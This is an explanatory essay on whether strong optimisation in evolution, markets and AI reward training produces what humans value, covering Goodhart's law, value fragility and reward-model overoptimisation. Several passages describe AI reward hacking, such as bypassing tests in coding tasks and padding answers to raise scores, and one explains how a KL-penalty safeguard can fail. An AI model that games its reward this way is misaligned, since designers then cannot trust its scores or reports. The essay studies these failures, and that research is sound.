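# Whether strong optimisation produces outcomes that humans value

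## What the question asks

Over many rounds, natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, market competition favours businesses that make more money, and AI training favours behaviour that earns a higher reward score. People who write about these processes disagree on whether the results also tend to be what humans find good or beautiful.

Suppose someone designs an ecology of foxes and rabbits. If the foxes breed freely, they eat all the rabbits and then starve. The obvious fix is to make the foxes breed less, so that both populations last. In the wild, nobody adjusts the population from outside, so a gene for restraint would have to become more common through its own effects. But foxes without the gene would leave more cubs, and those cubs would eat the rabbits that the restrained foxes had spared. Some biologists before the mid-1960s, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, nevertheless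 expected predators to limit their own breeding. Natural selection sets the breeding rate of wild foxes according to which foxes leave descendants, and it is not obvious why that rate should match a designer's sense of how an ecology ought to look.

One side in the wider dispute holds that nothing makes an optimiser favour what humans like, so a match would be luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the biologists' expectation as a cautionary example. The other side holds that useful things tend also to be beautiful or morally good, so strong selection for usefulness also produces much of what people value.

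### The terms

An *optimiser* is any process that repeatedly favours some outcomes over others by a criterion, whether or not a mind directs it. Mathematicians use "optimisation" more narrowly. The University of Bayreuth's *Optimization* describes it as choosing a best decision from a set of feasible ones, where functions and relations fix in advance what "best" and "feasible" mean. Even then, the model's optimal solution may not be what the user wants, in which case someone has to revise the model. The broad sense is even less precise. *Defining optimization*, a statement of research aims in agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), says that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they know an optimising system when they see one.

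The *criterion* is what the process actually favours, which can differ from what anyone intended. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the process favours high-scoring candidates. For example, keeping the best of a thousand candidates applies more pressure than keeping the best of ten.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure the related idea of optimisation power. Rank all possible outcomes by the criterion and count how many are at least as good as the one that came about. If there are N outcomes in all and n of them are at least that good, then

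power in bits = log₂(N / n).

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight outcomes therefore takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Twenty bits are enough to hit a one-in-a-million target. Readers objected that the formula ignores the number of trials, so exhaustive search usually comes out as the best method. One of them, commenting on Yudkowsky's follow-up essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), suggested distinguishing power, which an observer can see in the outcome, from pressure, the effort that goes into the search.

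The formula gives a number only relative to a ranking of outcomes. A state of the fox ecology might be in the top millionth when ranked by the number of cubs, but in the middle when ranked by how much people would like it. It would then score 20 bits on the first ranking and one bit on the second, which is about what a random draw would achieve. A high score therefore shows that a process is strong, but not whether people will like the result.

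*Human value* is what people judge good, morally or aesthetically, on reflection. It is distinct from what they click on or buy, which is much easier to count. A *proxy* is a measurable criterion that stands in for what people want. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it measured once someone makes it a target.

### Three optimisers

The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a species vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Any trait that meets all three can be expected to evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* stresses that the process is also cyclical. Long-legged wolves catch some prey that other wolves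 would narrowly miss, so genes for long legs become a little more common, and many repetitions of this step produce adaptation. Whether a trait is pleasant or cruel matters to this process only so far as it changes the number of offspring.

Markets can select in a similar way, even if nobody in them is trying to be selected. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. In his account, firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners' reasoning or motives. Realised positive profit is a weaker criterion than maximum profit, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. Blume and Easley (2007), in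 *Market Competition and Selection*, review models in which prices shift as capital moves between firms. In some of these models, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones, so a market does not necessarily select for efficiency, let alone the public good.

To train an AI model by reward, developers give each of its many responses a numerical score and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score may come from a fixed rule, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Where no rule is adequate, developers often use the score from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict human ratings. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. *The Missing Half* (2026) gives the example of bypassing the tests in a coding task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the term to several mechanisms, including exploiting a flaw in a learned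 reward and neglecting qualities the reward does not measure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that lengthen their answers, or add correct but unnecessary steps to a mathematical solution, without getting more answers right. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reward hacking increases as models are optimised more strongly for an imperfect proxy for what designers want.

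### Three questions that people run together

"Does strong optimisation produce what humans value?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question.

The question can mean whether an optimiser that is indifferent to people produces what they value. Natural selection is the clear example. Nobody chose the number of surviving offspring as a guide to beauty or kindness, so if natural selection does produce beautiful or kind things, that needs a separate explanation. The features that make a thing work might also make it pleasing, or human taste, which is partly a product of evolution, might have come to favour what works. Each of these explanations needs its own evidence.

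The question can also be whether an optimiser aimed at a proxy for human values produces what people value. A developer who trains a model on predicted human ratings chose that criterion because it correlates with what people want. Pessimists can therefore no longer argue that there is no reason to expect the outcomes to match human values, but they can still dispute whether the match lasts as optimisation gets stronger.

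The question can also be about whether competition among many agents produces what those agents value. Even if every agent has ordinary human values, the outcome may be one that none of them would choose, because each agent's survival depends on how it does against its rivals. Alchian's account suggests that much depends on how strong the competition is. An owner who spends money on handsome buildings or generous wages can stay in business as long as competitors are no more efficient overall. If a competitor finds a cheaper way to operate, the same spending may put the owner out of business, unless it pays for itself through loyal customers or better work.

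Real cases mix these questions. The foxes face an indifferent criterion and also compete with each other. Profit is partly a proxy for what buyers want, and firms compete for it. But an answer to one question does not carry over to the others. Evidence that cooperation benefits agents who meet repeatedly is little help in judging whether the answer with the highest reward score is a good one. A proof that proxies fail under strong optimisation would not help explain why birdsong is beautiful, since nobody set up natural selection as a proxy for human taste.

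### Ordinary cases and extreme ones

Even if the optimist is right that useful things usually look better than useless ones, and that answers raters like are usually more accurate, these correlations may not hold among the most optimised cases.

Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why the highest value of one quantity usually doesn't coincide with the highest value of another quantity correlated with it. Tennis players with faster serves tend to be better, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. On a scatter plot, the points for two correlated quantities typically form an ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner, so the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

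He explains the ellipse with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 will be at 3. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above. Adding the two factors gives roughly 5.5 for the richest person in the small group and 6 for the richest in the large one. The richest person overall is therefore unlikely to be one of the most intelligent, even though intelligence helps at every level and never trades off against conscientiousness.

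The ten are still richer on average than the 500, so someone who could see only intelligence scores and wanted to pick a rich person should pick from the ten. In this model the correlation between intelligence and wealth is about 0.71, so people 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence are on average about 2.8 above it in wealth. The shortfall grows in proportion to the score, but average wealth keeps rising. Lewis's result therefore supports the claim that the top scorer by the proxy is not the best by human values, but not the claim that pushing the proxy further makes things worse.

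The second claim needs an additional mechanism. One possibility is a hidden trade-off, which Lewis considers as a rival explanation. For example, beyond a certain height a basketball player may lose more in agility than he gains in reach. Another possibility is that the optimiser finds kinds of outcomes that were rare among the ordinary cases. For example, length may be a fair sign of care in answers that people write for each other. Once training rewards length, though, a model can produce long, careless answers, and no amount of data on the human answers would have revealed the problem.

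The extremes of two correlated measures sometimes coincide. A reader of Lewis's essay ran simulations and reported that, with a correlation above about 0.95, the same case ranks first on both measures more than half the time, and more often still in small samples. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* cites feedback, where one success makes the next more likely. Its example is a bodybuilder who put his earnings into property that then rose in value. With such feedback, the correlation among ordinary cases understates how often the extremes coincide. An optimist about beauty or morality could use this argument, but would have to show that the feedback occurs there.

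"What people value" is not a single quantity either. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, uses the example of happiness, which can mean how people rate their lives, how much positive emotion they feel or how meaningful they find their existence. These are mostly correlated, but Scandinavia leads on life ratings and Latin America on positive emotion. Two people who agree about every ordinary case may therefore disagree about which country is happier. They could similarly disagree about whether a strongly optimised world was good.

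### What each kind of evidence can show

We can show by argument alone that strong optimisation is not guaranteed to produce outcomes humans value. One coherent example of a powerful optimiser with a repugnant goal is enough. But we can't learn from the example how common such optimisers are, or whether the ones that exist resemble it.

A mathematical model is useful largely because it shows which of its assumptions the conclusion depends on. For instance, independent factors make the extremes of two related quantities diverge, whereas strong enough feedback can keep them aligned. We need measurements to tell whether foxes, firms or language models satisfy the assumptions.

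In an experiment, researchers choose the criterion and how strongly to select for it, then observe the result, which may be something nobody had thought to put in a model. Experiments are limited in scale, however, because a laboratory population passes through few generations, and does so in an artificial setting. A bad result proves that this population could respond that way, not that every population would.

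Researchers who observe nature and real markets can study far stronger selection pressure over far longer periods, but they have to infer the selection criterion and mostly see survivors. Survival can mislead, as Alchian showed with a model from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, through luck alone. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, rather than because of any trait that was selected for.

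Selection can also distort correlations. Another of Lewis's readers noted that pupils' mathematical and verbal test scores are positively correlated across all pupils but tend to be negatively correlated within a single American school, because a school tends to admit pupils with similar totals. People may have filtered old buildings and tools in a similar way, by keeping those that were useful or beautiful enough to be worth the trouble. Usefulness and beauty could then appear negatively correlated among the survivors even if they were positively correlated among everything ever made.

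## The argument that optimisers have no reason to share human tastes

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic argument in two essays. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he discusses the biologists who expected predators to limit their own breeding. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), he generalises the lesson and says that he also has AI in mind. Neither essay numbers its steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

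1. An optimiser ranks outcomes by its own criterion.
2. The outcomes people like are a small part of what is possible.
3. Nothing links the optimiser's ranking to the human one.
4. So there is no reason to expect the two rankings to correlate, and an optimiser will probably miss the few outcomes that people like.

Natural selection does not literally rank anything. In a predator species short of food, one mutation might make its carriers breed less, while another makes them breed as much as they can and eat their neighbours' young. A human planner would think of the first at once and find the second appalling, but the second would rapidly replace the first in the population. Yudkowsky also sees no reason why the humane mutation should arise sooner, since the two look about equally simple. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected small populations of beetles,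 and the adults began eating eggs and larvae.

The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that nobody has given a reason to expect an optimiser's rankings to match human ones, so the burden of proof is on the optimist. The strong version is that the rankings are unrelated, which needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky holds both about the biologists. He writes that natural selection and the biologists' sense of beauty had "no principled reason for their outputs to correlate", and that in fact they did not.

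Unrelated rankings of outcomes can still conflict. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it. An optimiser that is indifferent to people but uses the same resources may therefore produce a worse outcome by human standards than a random draw would.

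### Why the humane solution comes to mind first

Yudkowsky also tries to explain how capable scientists got this wrong. If a tribe expected a food shortage, someone might propose that each couple stop at one child, but nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt other couples' children. In his account, the brain is a search process that generates options its owner would rank highly and skips the rest. This works well for deciding what to do but badly for predicting a process with a different ranking, because the option that process ranks highest may never come to mind.

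Yudkowsky thinks people then keep the conclusion but find other reasons for it. A biologist who said "I would make predators breed less, so evolution will too" would be easy to refute. The biologists instead proposed that groups that restrained their breeding would die out less often and send out more colonists. This is mathematically possible, but only under demanding conditions. Having found an argument for the outcome they wanted, they did not ask what else selection between groups might favour. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved this habit in tribal politics, where it helped to believe sincerely that what you wanted was best for everyone.

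Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay challenged several parts of this diagnosis. One asked for evidence that sincere believers persuade better, given that most people detect lies at about chance. Another pointed out that humans short of resources often did find the ugly solution, by enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that such a solution would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the biologists. He added that people may project the values of the rich world rather than those of humanity. His reply makes it more plausible that the biologists made this error, but it also means that "human taste" is less uniform than the argument implies.

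The biologists may also have started from an observation. A reader of the 2007 essay noted that elephants and lions have few young at a time compared with frogs and spiders, so something evidently limits them. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from restraint for the sake of others, since a bird that lays four large eggs instead of eight small ones may be raising as many surviving chicks as it can. The distinction is sound, but it does not show whether the biologists began with the observation or with the idea of restraint. Yudkowsky offers no letters or notebooks as evidence, and infers the order mainly from the uglier possibilities that the biologists failed to consider.

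Even if Yudkowsky is right about the psychology, wishful thinkers can reach true conclusions, as he grants in principle. Mathematicians often sense that a result is true before they look for a proof, and this is safe because others can check the proof. His diagnosis is a good reason to discount an optimist's confidence, but it is not evidence about what an optimiser will produce. A pessimist drawn to grim conclusions could make the same mistake in the other direction.

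### The fragility of value

The argument so far concerns optimisers whose criterion has nothing to do with people, but someone who builds a machine would presumably give it goals that resemble human ones. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that resemblance is not enough. His fragility thesis is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from the standards by which people revise them.

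Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with every human value except boredom, which finds the single best experience and replays it forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, spends its existence in a pleasant illusion. A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though he is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most harm.

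One objection is that boredom is useful, because a mind that kept repeating itself would stop learning and competition should eliminate it. Yudkowsky answers by pointing to the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Someone who moves to a city for a year should try many restaurants in the first months and then mostly go back to the best. An optimiser with a longer future would explore for longer, but it too would stop once it was likely to lose more than it gained from another trial. People still want novelty after that point, because evolution turned a useful habit into a dislike of repetition for its own sake.

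This argument answers the claim that all minds would get bored the way humans do, but it may exaggerate how dull an agent without human boredom would be. An agent that has to do science, build spacecraft and deal with rivals keeps meeting new problems and has to keep exploring, so its activity would stay varied for as long as those problems lasted.

Another objection is that a very intelligent mind would notice that its goal was worthless and change it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes Yudkowsky's reply. An agent with a false belief makes predictions that fail, which gives it a reason to correct the belief. An agent whose goal is bad by human standards gets no similar reason to change it, because it judges the results by that same goal. Greater intelligence may therefore make an optimiser more effective without making its goals more humane.

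Carlsmith also gives the fragility thesis a more precise form, though he stresses that it is not airtight. Let U be how good an outcome really is and V a slightly wrong version of U. Among familiar outcomes, U and V are correlated. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, then learning that an outcome has the highest possible V reveals nothing about its U:

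E[U | V is at its maximum] ≈ E[U].

The right-hand side is the average value of a random outcome, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anyone. The claim is therefore much stronger than Lewis's, because in his model the top scorers on one measure are still far above average on the other. Carlsmith notes that a defender of fragility has to explain when and why the correlation would vanish.

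### How single-minded, and how small a target

The first premise follows almost directly from the broad definition of an optimiser. But systems can vary in how hard they pursue their criterion. Grace describes a range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She can imagine a household robot that runs on a huge set of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and reliably tidies the house without searching for strange new ways to do it.

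She adds that buyers may prefer something milder than the extreme kind if a hard maximiser does damage whenever its goal is slightly off. But she expects the market to settle on more single-mindedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Her point seriously limits the argument as applied to AI products, but not as applied to natural selection, which has no buyers.

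The second premise, that people like only a small part of what is possible, depends on which possibilities one counts. It is plainly true of all arrangements of matter, but optimisers do not draw from all arrangements. For example, almost no way of piling up steel makes a bridge, yet a process that selects for carrying traffic will produce only bridges. The relevant share is therefore the share of working bridges that people would like, which could be large or small regardless of how many useless heaps of steel are possible.

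An AI system may not need to match one exact set of values. Grace argues that "human values" cover a range, since people would probably still differ after unlimited reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents in how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI system with values in that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by some other human. She also describes a wider range of non-human values for which incentives can still keep an agent from doing much harm, as laws do with most ill-intentioned people. She expects this wider range to shrink as the agent becomes more capable.

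### Possible links between the rankings

Natural selection shaped human taste, so the way humans rank outcomes and the way evolution ranks them have a common history. Yudkowsky accepts this; he calls evolution's creation of human values a kind of moral miracle of stupidity. This makes some agreement likely, but mainly about outcomes that mattered to human ancestors. It is unsurprising that people enjoy ripe fruit and the sight of healthy children. The breeding rate of foxes never affected human ancestors in the same way, so there is less reason to expect human taste to agree with selection about it. To establish a general link, an optimist would have to show that people respond to some feature that successful things share, whomever those things benefit.

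Machines have a more direct link to human tastes, because people choose what they are trained to do. Grace uses this link to argue against the fragility thesis. She compares human values to human faces, which could equally be called fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person might leave out boredom when writing down human values from memory, and she guesses that writing them down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it did in 2022.

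A system that learned from many examples would make smaller errors, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy. Grace does not see why errors like these would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky's examples set one component of value to zero, and Grace thinks we can learn little from them about the effects of small changes.

Her critics reply that generating typical examples is a different task from maximising a score. A face generator turns random numbers into images that resemble its training photographs, and it succeeds if its typical output looks like a face. A system that plans needs a scorer to estimate how good each proposed outcome is, and it searches for the outcome with the highest estimate. If someone searched all possible images for the one that a face detector rated most face-like, the result might look nothing like a person,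 because a thorough search finds the images that the detector gets most wrong. This could happen even if the detector were right about nearly every photograph ever taken.

Designers can combine a generator with a scorer by searching for high scores only among outcomes that the generator produces reasonably often. This avoids many of the scorer's errors, but it also rules out outcomes very unlike the training examples, which may include some of the best futures. People are also worse at judging plans than at recognising faces. Anyone can spot a missing nose, but a plan can impress every judge and still have consequences they would hate. Even a system that predicts human values accurately does not necessarily act on them.

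The face example is strong evidence that complexity alone does not stop a machine from learning what people value. It does not show whether the learned standard stays accurate when a system searches hard for the highest score.

### Evolution as an analogy for training

Much of the pessimist's evidence comes from biology, but in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that it is a poor guide to AI. People who forecast that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable often argue that evolution produced human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could supply them, and that AI training will do the same. Pope replies that each generation of animals learns a great deal over its lifetime and loses all of it at death, while differences in reproduction only slightly change the mix of inherited traits. AI training does not discard what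 a model has learned in this way.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict. That standard would rule out evolution even as an illustration of how AI might develop. It would also rule out most other arguments by analogy, since the mechanism behind one case rarely carries over exactly to another.

Pope is writing about the speed of progress, but his reasoning partly applies to values too. AI developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect the result and train again if people dislike it. The foxes and beetles are therefore weak evidence about how an AI system will behave when people have carefully chosen its target. They are still good evidence against the simpler idea Yudkowsky was attacking, that strong selection produces agreeable results by itself.

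### Whether the argument condemns other people too

Carlsmith asks what the fragility thesis implies about humans. The reasoning about U and V applies to any two agents, human or machine, whose values differ slightly, and people's values do differ. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's account, acting on those preferences would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions. Given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

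AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a utilitarian and a Christian who work together to reduce poverty. If they had far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each could regard the future the other would create as a disaster.

AI Impacts lists the counterargument that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith replies that this is a convenient empirical claim which nobody has yet defended. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but no one has shown that these similarities are sufficient for convergence. Without such a defence, the argument about optimisers applies to humans too. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, a person could not trust anyone else with it, or even trust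 herself after reading a book that changed her mind.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks that a great many people would do far better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. But if so, something must limit the damage that small differences in values do, and pessimists need to explain what it is and why it would not also protect people from an AI system with slightly wrong values. They could answer that two humans' values are probably much closer to each other than either's are to a trained network's, and that the limit might hold only when values are that close. But this answer depends on how far apart the values are, and the general argument includes no way to measure that.

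He also doubts that we should imagine one agent controlling everything. Grace made a similar point in an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*. The world is already full of people, corporations and political contests whose aims diverge from what most people value, and laws and social pressure push back against them. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the result depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. Grace finds the present situation alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse.

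### Where the weight falls

Most of the argument rests on the premise that nothing links an optimiser's ranking of outcomes to the human ranking. This is a reasonable default for natural selection, but it is false as it stands for AI systems trained on human judgements. For those systems, pessimists must instead argue from the fragility of human values that the link will be too weak. The dispute is then about how far the learned values are from human ones, how hard the system searches, and how quickly the outcome gets worse as either increases.

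In biology, the best test would be to have people judge randomly chosen adaptations against the alternatives that selection eliminated. Collections of charming or horrifying examples cannot settle the question, because their compilers chose them for effect. Breeding experiments are more useful than observation in the wild, because the experimenter can examine the lines that died out as well as those that survived, and can record a prediction in advance.

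For AI, researchers could train a scorer on one group's judgements, use it to pick the best of ten candidates, then of a thousand, then of a million, and ask other people to rate each winner. Ratings that kept rising or levelled off would support Grace, while a fall towards the rating of a random candidate would support Yudkowsky. They could also train separate scorers on people with different moral views and check whether each group detests the other's winners, as the fragility thesis predicts if it applies among humans. These tests only cover outcomes that human judges can assess, and the fragility thesis is mostly about outcomes far beyond that range.

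## Mathematical models of maximising an imperfect measure

In simple models, an optimiser that searches hard for the highest score on an imperfect measure can produce results ranging from steady improvement to unlimited loss. Much depends on how large the measure's rare errors are and on what the optimiser gives up to score higher.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a remark he made in 1975.

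In the *regressional* form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for noise that raised their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in agent foundations, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Lewis's fast-serving tennis players are another example.

In the *extremal* form, selection reaches cases so extreme that the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Someone who has learned on ordinary days how readings relate to damage will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

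The *causal* form occurs when someone changes the measure's value without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can alter the grades in the register without teaching the pupils anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that rewarding long answers could fail this way if length and quality are correlated only because they share a cause.

The *adversarial* form needs a second agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to kill them.

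Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid the regressional form of Goodhart's law, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to overcome. Both claims are right, because a statistician can correct the estimate of true value but still can't tell which high scorers were lucky.

### When more selection keeps helping

Let V be how good a candidate really is. (Carlsmith's formula used the same letter for the imperfect version.) Suppose the measure adds an error X, and that V and X are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is S = V + X. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

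E[V | S] = S / 2.

The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 4.6. The candidate with that score has a V of about 2.3. With a million candidates, the top score is about 6.9 and that candidate's V is about 3.4.

Someone who could observe V directly would get 3.2 from the thousand and 4.9 from the million. Picking by score therefore yields 0.9 less from the thousand and 1.4 less from the million. The shortfall grows, but the V of the candidate picked by score also rises, and it would keep rising as more candidates were added.

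Halving each score gives an accurate estimate of V, but it leaves the candidates in the same order, so the same one ranks first. The correction only improves the choice if some scores are noisier than others, because the noisier ones should then shrink more.

The model has to change for the top-scoring outcome to be worth no more than a random one, as in Carlsmith's version of the fragility thesis.

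### Rare but enormous errors

The error could instead be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are then still rare, but far more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose V is as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. One candidate in a thousand then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. (These errors are all positive, but adding a constant to every score would not change the winner.) V almost never exceeds 5, so nearly all of a score of 100 comes from error.

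A candidate can score 10 with a V of 5 and an error of 5, or with an average V and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first combination is about 72 billion times as likely as the second, because two moderately unusual values are far more probable than one extreme value. With the heavy-tailed errors, the second is about 17,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score is evidence of a huge error and provides almost no information about V.

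| Candidates | V of the best candidate | V of the top scorer, normal errors | V of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With ten candidates, the two kinds of error give about the same result because a huge error is unlikely in such a small group. A designer who tested only weak selection could not distinguish the two kinds of error.

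Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than that of V. (They need a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailedness.) Then, as the threshold t rises,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

In the limit, selection does not raise the expected value of V, the true value. But if the errors have sufficiently light tails, and V is independent of them and has no upper limit, V's expected value provably grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

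Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on a safeguard that developers use when they train language models on a reward model's score. The developers subtract a penalty from the score based on how far the trained model has moved from the original. They measure this with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

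With heavy-tailed rewards this can fail completely. A model could behave as before except that one answer in a million scores above 10 million. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, while the value of its typical answers would stay the same. If the original model's rewards have the 1/x³ tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. If they followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would produce a divergence of about 50 million. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails a model can always have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If V itself is light-tailed, such a model's average V ends up no higher than the original model's.

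The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might allow V to grow too. Developers could also rule out the problem by capping the reward. But if the large values are real, a cap creates a new error. For example, a share-trading system with capped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

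To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring inputs. The best one would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 if the language model produced it one time in a hundred.

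This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the measure is unbiased at every level of V. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 have noisy scores, and all others have exact ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy group, so the expected V of the selected candidates never exceeds 1, however strong the selection. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because candidates with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why earlier experiments found real quality falling under strong optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed.

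### Useless, harmful or benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as someone optimises the measure. They call the law *weak* when over-optimising is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful, and prove that which case holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence and adds the term *benign*. The normal example above is benign in the ordinary sense of the word, because more selection always brings more value.

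Whether extra selection is useless or harmful can depend on the alternative. With the heavy-tailed errors, someone who picks the best of a million does slightly better than someone who picks at random, but much worse than someone who picks the best of ten. The extra selection is therefore harmful if the person would otherwise have stopped at ten, but merely wasted effort if they would otherwise have picked at random. Independent errors alone cannot push the winner's expected V below the average, because a higher V always raises a candidate's score. A below-average result requires that the optimiser can raise the score by reducing V.

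### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximises an imperfect measure of what people value. The world has several attributes, and people benefit from more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A designer gives the machine a proxy that counts some attributes and omits the rest, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. The model has no noise, and the proxy is accurate about every attribute it includes.

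In one example, there are two attributes, a and b, with V = √a + √b and a limit of a + b ≤ 100. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of an attribute adds less to V than the one before. The world starts at a = 20 and b = 20, with 60 units of resources unused, and the proxy counts only a.

The machine first uses the spare resources to raise a from 20 to 80 without changing b, and V rises from 8.9 to 13.4. After that, it can only raise a further by reducing b. This lowers V, because b is scarce and each unit of it adds more to V than another unit of a.

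| a, b | V with square roots | V with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| 80, 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 90, 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99, 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99, 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100, 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

The best possible outcome is 50 of each, where the square roots add up to 14.1. The worst outcome the machine reaches scores 10, which is still better than the 8.9 at the start. People who could choose only between this machine and no machine would be better off with it, and better off still if they could switch it off at (80, 20).

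If V = ln a + ln b instead, the machine takes the same path and V again rises at first, but V is below its starting level by the time b has fallen to 1, and it keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero. Logarithms suit an attribute that people cannot do without, such as breathable air. The proxy, the constraint and the machine are the same in both cases, so the amount of harm depends entirely on how much people need the attribute that the designer left out.

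Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the general case, if the machine's changes settle on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so its changes would not yet have settled.

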